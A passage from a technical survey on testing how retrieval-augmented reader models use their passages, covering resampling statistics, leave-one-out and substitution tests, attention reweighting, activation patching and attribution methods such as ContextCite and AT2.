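If the two readers' shares have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their mean shares. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, which doesn't match the formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two readers.

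Pairing matters for another reason when comparing the gold passage with distractors in the same map. Their shares add up to one, so the gold share and the distractors' share covary negatively. Treating them as independent therefore makes the result look more precise than it is. With one distractor, the standard error is 29% too small. With 20, it is about 5% too small if we compare the gold share with the distractors' average share.

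Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions. A reader with 144 heads that writes three-token answers to 100 independent questions produces 43,200 gold shares. Treating those shares as independent would make the standard error about 21 times too small if the shares within a question were nearly identical. In a bootstrap, a researcher draws 100 questions at random with replacement, keeps all the weights for each, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where the standard formula works, but it is convenient for medians and ratios.

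Questions may come in groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together when resampling, because they aren't independent. Questions about the same passage should also be resampled together, which *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, can do. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

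If the researcher chose a layer or head because it had the highest gold share, each resample should repeat that choice, because such choices can be unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that pairs of circuits found for the same task from resampled prompts had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. Testing every head separately also produces false positives. With 144 heads and a 5% threshold, about seven would appear significant by chance, so the threshold needs a correction for the number of tests.

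Results for different kinds of distractor belong in separate columns, because they differ in difficulty and their mix varies with the retrieval settings. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) scores how distracting an irrelevant passage is by the probability that a model, given only that passage, answers instead of declining. Adding a passage with a score above 0.8 alongside the gold passage lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, and weaker distractors lowered it much less. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), 60.6% of Natural Questions queries had at least one hard distractor among the top five passages, and 84.2% had one among the top 25. If the average gold share falls when the number of passages rises from five to 25, the cause could therefore be harder distractors as well as more of them.

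Results should also be reported separately for right and wrong answers, and for questions the reader can answer without passages, because pooling these groups can reverse a comparison. *Seeing but Not Believing (2025)*, a study of models that process images and text, plots attention to the evidence in each layer separately for right and wrong answers. Deep layers attended strongly to the evidence in both cases, which an average over all answers could not have shown.

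Each split leaves fewer questions per group. Dividing a test into four equal groups doubles the standard error in each, and some groups may be very small. In the belief study, for example, Gemma 3 27B gave only 25 wrong answers. For distractor type, researchers can avoid this problem by giving the reader every question twice, once with random distractors and once with BM25 distractors. Each column then contains all the questions, and researchers can calculate the difference between the columns for each question.

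## Tests that change the input or the attention

To find out what a model would have answered under other conditions, researchers change the passages or the model's internal computation and compare the new answer with the old one. An attention map can't show this because it records a single run. Changing the passages only requires running the model again, so it also works for commercial models whose attention weights are secret.

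### Removing one passage at a time

In a leave-one-out test, removing a document often leaves the model's answer unchanged but lowers its probability. Researchers therefore also record the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a fixed answer, measured in nats. A drop of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 3 nats divides it by about 20.

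Hoffer and colleagues tested whether INTRA's retrieval scores identify passages that the answer depends on. They gave the reader model 20 retrieved passages for each of 7,384 HotpotQA questions and removed each passage in turn, which took 147,680 runs.

| INTRA's rank for the removed passage | Drop in EM (points) | Drop in log-likelihood (nats) | Gold passages at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 1.43 | 72% |
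| 2 | 5.7 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.41 | 20% |
| 4–5 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 8% |
| 6–10 | −0.5 | 0.07 | 3% |
| 11–20 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 1% |

Removing a highly ranked passage does more damage, but the last column accounts for nearly all of this pattern. Removing a gold passage at rank 1 did 2.06 nats of damage on average. Since 72% of the passages at that rank were gold, the gold passages alone would bring the rank's average to 1.48 nats, even if removing the others did no damage. The observed average is 1.43 nats.

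Among gold passages alone, the increase in loss grew as the rank got worse, reaching 3.54 nats at ranks 11 to 20. Hoffer and colleagues interpret this as the decoder relying less on gold passages that INTRA ranks lower, but the larger increase suggests that it relies on them more. When both gold passages were in the context, the one with the higher score was the more important one in 47.3% of cases, which is no better than chance. INTRA's scores therefore separate gold passages from distractors well but don't indicate which gold passage matters more.

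On two-step questions, the gold passage containing the answer mattered far more than the other gold passage, the bridge. Removing the answer passage lowered the answer's log-probability by 6.05 nats, which divides its probability by about 420. Removing the bridge passage lowered it by 0.16 nats, a factor of 1.2. For example, a model asked where Ada Lovelace's father was born can answer without the passage naming Lord Byron if it learned in training who her father was, or if it picks the only birthplace in the remaining passages.

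### Altered facts and distractors alone

A researcher can change the fact stated in the gold passage instead of removing the passage. If the passage now says that Lovelace was born in Bristol and the model answers "Bristol", that answer almost certainly came from the passage, because neither the other passages nor the model's parametric knowledge would supply it. Substitution is therefore a more specific test than removal, which can lower an answer's probability for many reasons.

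Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on documents that contradicted what the models knew. They first checked that a model knew a fact, such as the capital of France, and then gave it a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as Tokyo. In at least 92% of these runs, the model gave the document's answer and named the document as its source. They had instructed the models to trust a relevant document over their own knowledge, so the rate could be much lower without that instruction.

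If substituting "Bristol" for "London" in the passage changes the model's answer to "Bristol", the passage can override the model's parametric knowledge, but this doesn't show that the model needed the passage in the original run. It may answer from parametric knowledge when the passage agrees, and follow the passage only when the two conflict. A model that keeps answering "London" may still have processed the altered passage but given it little weight because it was implausible.

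Another test removes all the gold passages and leaves only distractors. In *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering*, Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022) tested reader models this way on two datasets whose questions need several pieces of evidence. HotpotQA includes questions such as which of two basketball players is older. StrategyQA contains only yes-or-no questions with implicit steps, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" For both datasets, they trained UnifiedQA-large, a question-answering model based on T5, on contexts where highly ranked distractors replaced some of the gold passages.

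They first varied the proportion of gold passages that survived, from 20% to 100%, training and testing a reader at each level.

| Questions | 20% of gold passages | 100% of gold passages |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, accuracy | 63% | 66% |
| HotpotQA, yes-or-no questions, accuracy | 70.9% | 79.8% |
| HotpotQA, other questions, F1 | about 0.3 | about 0.7 |

The StrategyQA reader gained almost nothing from five times as much evidence. To find out why, Liang and colleagues gave the trained readers only part of the input for questions whose context included all the gold passages. The HotpotQA reader did worse when it had only the distractors. The StrategyQA reader did almost as well with the distractors alone as with the full context, and much better than with the question alone, so it was using the passages but didn't need the gold ones.

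The type of answer explains some of this. A reader can't copy "yes" from a passage, and it gets about half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so evidence has less room to help. But the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA did show a gain. Human annotators with access to Wikipedia got about 87% of the StrategyQA questions right, so people can find the answers. Liang and colleagues don't explain why the reader relies on distractors. Their distractors came from a retrieval system built to find evidence for each step of a question, so some may have been useful passages without a gold label. For example, a passage that gives Aristotle's dates is enough to show that he didn't use a laptop, whether or not an annotator chose it.

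Strong attention to the gold passages would therefore have been misleading in the StrategyQA reader, which could answer nearly as well without them.

### Changing the attention weights

Removing a passage changes both what the reader can attend to and how it divides its attention among the remaining passages. A researcher can test the division separately by leaving the text unchanged and overwriting the attention weights. Akimoto and colleagues did this to find out why FiD readers trained on different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages scored so differently on the same questions. The readers' attention maps differed, but that alone doesn't show that attention caused the difference in scores.

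For one decoder layer and one answer token, let $c_{pj}$ be the weight on token $j$ of passage $p$. They replaced it with

$$c'_{pj} = w_p\,\frac{c_{pj}}{\sum_{j'}c_{pj'}},\qquad w_p=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{n^+ + r\,n^-} & \text{if } p \text{ is relevant}\\[2ex] \dfrac{r}{n^+ + r\,n^-} & \text{if } p \text{ is irrelevant}\end{cases}$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of relevant and irrelevant passages. The fraction keeps the reader's own distribution of attention within the passage, and $w_p$ sets the passage's attention share. Every irrelevant passage then gets $r$ times as much attention as a relevant one. At $r = 1$, all passages get equal shares, and at $r = 0$, the reader ignores the irrelevant ones.

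Akimoto and colleagues tried values of 1, 0.1 and 0 in all layers. When three of ten passages are relevant, those three receive 30%, 81% and 100% of the attention, respectively. When three of sixty are relevant, they receive 5%, 34% and 100%.

Giving the readers the same division of attention between passages brought their scores closer together, with both ten and sixty passages. This division therefore accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. The rest must come from something the formula does not change, such as the encoder or the choice of tokens within a passage.

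The intervention is also rather unnatural because it imposes one ratio on every layer, although the early layers of these readers normally barely distinguish relevant from irrelevant passages. And it needs relevance labels, so it can help diagnose a reader but can't improve one in use.

For practical use, Akimoto and colleagues made the reader's own preferences sharper or flatter. If $m_p$ is a passage's attention share, its new share is

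$$w_p = \frac{m_p^{1/T}}{\sum_q m_q^{1/T}}$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. Suppose the gold passage and two distractors have shares of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. A temperature of 2 flattens these to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.26, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.24, 0.66 and 0.11. Sharpening here takes attention away from the gold passage, because it favours whichever passage already leads.

For each reader, they used half of the questions to choose a temperature from seven values between 0.125 and 8, then measured EM on the other half. Adjusting the temperature improved EM without retraining for readers whose test contexts had a different proportion of relevant passages from their training contexts. Readers trained on noisier contexts did best with higher temperatures. This supports the team's conjecture that these readers are too selective when evidence is plentiful.

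In FiD, setting one passage's attention weights to zero in every decoder layer and rescaling the rest gives exactly the same output as deleting the passage, because the passage's content reaches the decoder only through that attention. In a decoder-only reader, the two interventions differ because blocking the answer's attention to a document doesn't remove the information from it that is already in the representations of the question and later documents.

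### Activation patching

Activation patching tests individual components of the model. An activation is the vector that a component, such as an attention head, produces at one token. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and saves the activations. Then they repeat one run with a single activation copied in from the other. If the output moves toward the other run's output, the copied activation carries some of the information that made the two runs differ.

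Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompt told the model to add "[1]" after an answer only if it came from the document supplied. In the clean run, the document was relevant ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"). In the corrupted run, it was a random fact of the same form and length, which kept the tokens of the two prompts aligned. After the answer, they measured $D$, the model's score for an opening bracket minus its score for a full stop, and calculated

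$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises $D$ to 1 in the corrupted run scores 0.5, so it restores half of the tendency to cite.

Many components contributed to citation. Replacing a single layer 15 head's activation with its activation from the corrupted run removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but copying a single clean head into the corrupted run typically restored only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that several conditions must hold at once. This would explain the asymmetry, because if a citation needs both A and B, removing A prevents it, but restoring A without B does little. A head's measured importance therefore depends heavily on the direction of patching.

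The most informative location was the word "Uganda" in the question, where patching the activation could produce or suppress a citation even though the text is the same in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that has already appeared in the document. The activation at the answer was not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suspect that the model cites by matching names, in a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

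That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Their unrelated documents were random facts that would rarely mention the country or person in the question, so a matching name and a relevant document nearly always occurred together. BM25 would supply documents that could have separated the two, such as one about Uganda's lakes. They also didn't trace how the model produces its answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

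The components do have some effect on citing. When van Dort and Heuss multiplied the outputs of the important ones by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with hardly any loss of correct answers. On HotpotQA, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the model still failed to do this in nearly every answer.

A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues studied what determines the reply, which they call the source report. After the model had answered, they edited its cache, which stores the keys and values of all the tokens it has processed. They then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

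Afendulev and colleagues removed the document from the cache or replaced it with another. Neither change altered any of the reports from the four models. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it. Next, the researchers kept the original document and replaced the cached question and answer with those from a run that had the same wording but a different document. Every report then changed to match the other run.

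One test replaced only the question's cache in runs where the model had taken a false answer from its document. The replacement cache came from a run with an irrelevant document. This changed at least 97.9% of the reports in each of three models, but only 14.2% in Qwen3-32B.

So the model reports its source from traces left in the question and answer while it was answering, without looking at the document again. A map of its attention during the report would therefore reveal little about whether it had used the document. The unchanged reports don't show that the document was irrelevant to the answer, because its influence had already reached the question and answer before the edit.

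Afendulev and colleagues can't yet tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a supporting document was available. They kept only runs that produced the expected answer and report, and they used only one wording of the source question, so the results don't establish that source reports are generally accurate.

### Estimating effects from many removals

Leave-one-out takes one run per passage, which becomes expensive when a researcher wants an effect for every sentence. It also misses combinations. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead remove random subsets. Each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, and for each subset they record the probability $f$ that the model gives to its original answer. They then fit

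$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed and 0 if it was removed. The weight $w_i$ estimates the sentence's effect. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough to fit an accurate model for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer.

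Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their ContextCite estimates with each sentence's attention share, averaged over all layers and heads. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also checked how well each method predicted the effect of new random removals. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, another small model, so testing it only on Llama would have made it seem far more reliable than it is.

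AT2, the method from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, gives each head a learned coefficient. If $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $i$, averaged over the answer's tokens, the source's score is

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are equal. AT2 learns them from 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals each, fitting them so that the resulting scores best predict the effects of those removals. It then scores a new answer without removing anything.

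AT2 matched methods that remove text for every answer, and it consistently beat averaged attention. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. The head with the largest coefficient attends to tokens closely related to the answer, whereas averaged attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The learned coefficients also worked on datasets that AT2 was not trained on.

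Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 answers at 32 runs each. After training, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of a single run. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using each head's attention to a region to predict the effect of removing that region.

These tests all assume that the effect of removing a source correctly measures its influence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) challenges that assumption by testing whether removal can distinguish between statements a model took from its documents and statements it produced from parametric knowledge. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen statement of the first kind scores higher than one of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out reached only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, tested on one of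 them with 64 removals per statement, reached 0.51. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75.

The paper attributes the weak results to redundancy, since other documents or the model's own knowledge can often supply the same statement.

### Where removal misleads

When either of two passages is enough to answer a question, leave-one-out shows no effect for either, but removing passages at random does. If each passage is removed half the time, the reader is always right when the first passage is present and right half the time when it is absent, so the estimated effect is 0.5. With ten such passages, the estimate for each falls to 0.002, because at least one of the other nine nearly always remains.

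Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on some removals that were not used to fit it.

Removing duplicate passages together reveals effects that removing them one at a time misses. In *CUE-R* (2026), removing both supporting passages did far more damage than removing either one, while adding a copy of a passage often left the answer unchanged. However, a researcher has to find the duplicates first, and automatic filtering of test questions can hide the problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of long illustrated documents, examined a test set whose makers had chosen questions by masking parts of the page and keeping the clear cases. This kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once on the page but only 37% of those whose evidence was repeated there. Masking will therefore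 look more reliable on such a test set than it is on ordinary documents.

Deleting text can also produce an input unlike the reader's usual inputs, or change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a sentence about John is followed by one about Charlie and then one beginning with "He". Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John, so the deletion creates a false statement. Deleting whole passages avoids most such cases, but it changes the number of passages and, in a decoder-only reader, the position of everything after the gap. Replacing the deleted passage with an unrelated one of the same length keeps both constant. AT2's training masks the tokens instead, which keeps the positions but still leaves broken references.

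Answers of several sentences cause a different problem, because later sentences can depend on earlier ones. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the age follows from the birth year. Removing the document but keeping the first sentence will barely affect the second, although both depend on the document. The same happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. To measure the document's whole effect, the researcher has to let the model write its reasoning again without the document.

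Even a large, genuine effect doesn't show whether the reader connected Byron to Lovelace or just took the only birthplace it could find. To test this, the researcher can rewrite the bridge passage to name another man as Lovelace's father and add a passage saying that this man was born in Bristol. A reader that follows the link should now answer "Bristol". If it still answers "London", it has either ignored the link or relied on parametric knowledge instead. Using invented people rules out parametric knowledge as the explanation.

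### A protocol for one reader

These tests are more useful together than separately. For a FiD reader with ten passages per question, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Run the reader without passages, and note which questions it answers correctly from parametric knowledge.
2. Build two contexts for each question, with the same gold passage and nine random distractors in one and nine BM25 distractors in the other. Read the BM25 distractors, at least for a sample of questions, to find any that support the answer.
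3. Run both contexts and save the attention share of every passage in each layer and head. Choose the layers and heads on half of the questions and report results for the other half.
4. Replace each passage in turn with a new random passage of similar length, and record the drop in the original answer's log-likelihood. Replacing the gold passage also serves as the distractor-only test.
5. Change the answer in the gold passage, for instance from "London" to "Bristol" wherever it occurs, and see whether the reader follows.
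6. Restore the original text, lower the gold passage's attention share in the chosen layers, and see whether the answer's probability falls.

Swapping one random distractor for another should have almost no effect, so step 4 also shows how much the log-likelihood varies when nothing relevant has changed. A drop counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes from those swaps. Attention counts as high if it is above the uniform share. Steps 3 to 5 take 12 runs per context, so each question needs about 25 runs in all, which is practical for a small reader.

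In an invented example, the question about Lovelace's birthplace comes with BM25 distractors. The reader gives "London" a probability of 0.80, the uniform share is 0.10, and swapping random distractors changes the log-likelihood by up to 0.05 nats.

| Passage replaced | Attention share | Probability of "London" afterwards | Drop (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.34 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| Lovelace's tutors | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
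| Her birth at Piccadilly Terrace | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Her childhood illnesses | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Each of these passages falls into a different cell of the following table.

| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High attention** | The reader probably uses the passage. | The reader may have examined and rejected the passage, or it may not need it because of a duplicate or parametric knowledge. |
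| **Low attention** | The attention measure probably missed a head or layer, or the replacement disrupted the input. | The passage probably made little difference, unless a duplicate hid its effect. |

When a gold passage has high attention and a large effect, the natural next test is to alter the fact it contains. If the reader gives the altered answer, "Bristol", it took the answer from the passage. If it gives some third answer, the passage may have helped less directly, for instance by making another passage easier to interpret. A distractor can also have high attention and a large effect. If replacing it raises the probability of the right answer, the distractor had been misleading the reader.

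High attention with a small effect needs the most careful interpretation, because the cell includes both useless passages and good evidence. If step 1 showed that the reader answers "London" without passages, the gold passage may only confirm that answer. Otherwise, the researcher should look for duplicates of the gold passage and remove them all at once. The passage about the tutors supports no answer, so the reader most likely attended to it because it shares many words with the question.

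When a passage gets low attention but replacing it has a large effect, the researcher should look at the separate heads before concluding that attention is irrelevant. In FiD, some head must have attended to the passage, unless the replacement text itself distracted the model. A second replacement with different text will usually show whether it did. The passage may also be mislabeled. BM25 supplied the Piccadilly Terrace passage as a distractor, but it does give her birthplace.

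When another passage contains the same information, low attention to a passage and a small effect are weak evidence that the reader can't use it. If the reader takes the birthplace from the first of two equivalent passages and barely attends to the second, both measures will be low for the second. The reader might still have used the second passage if the first had been missing, and the only way to test this is to remove the first and run the reader again.
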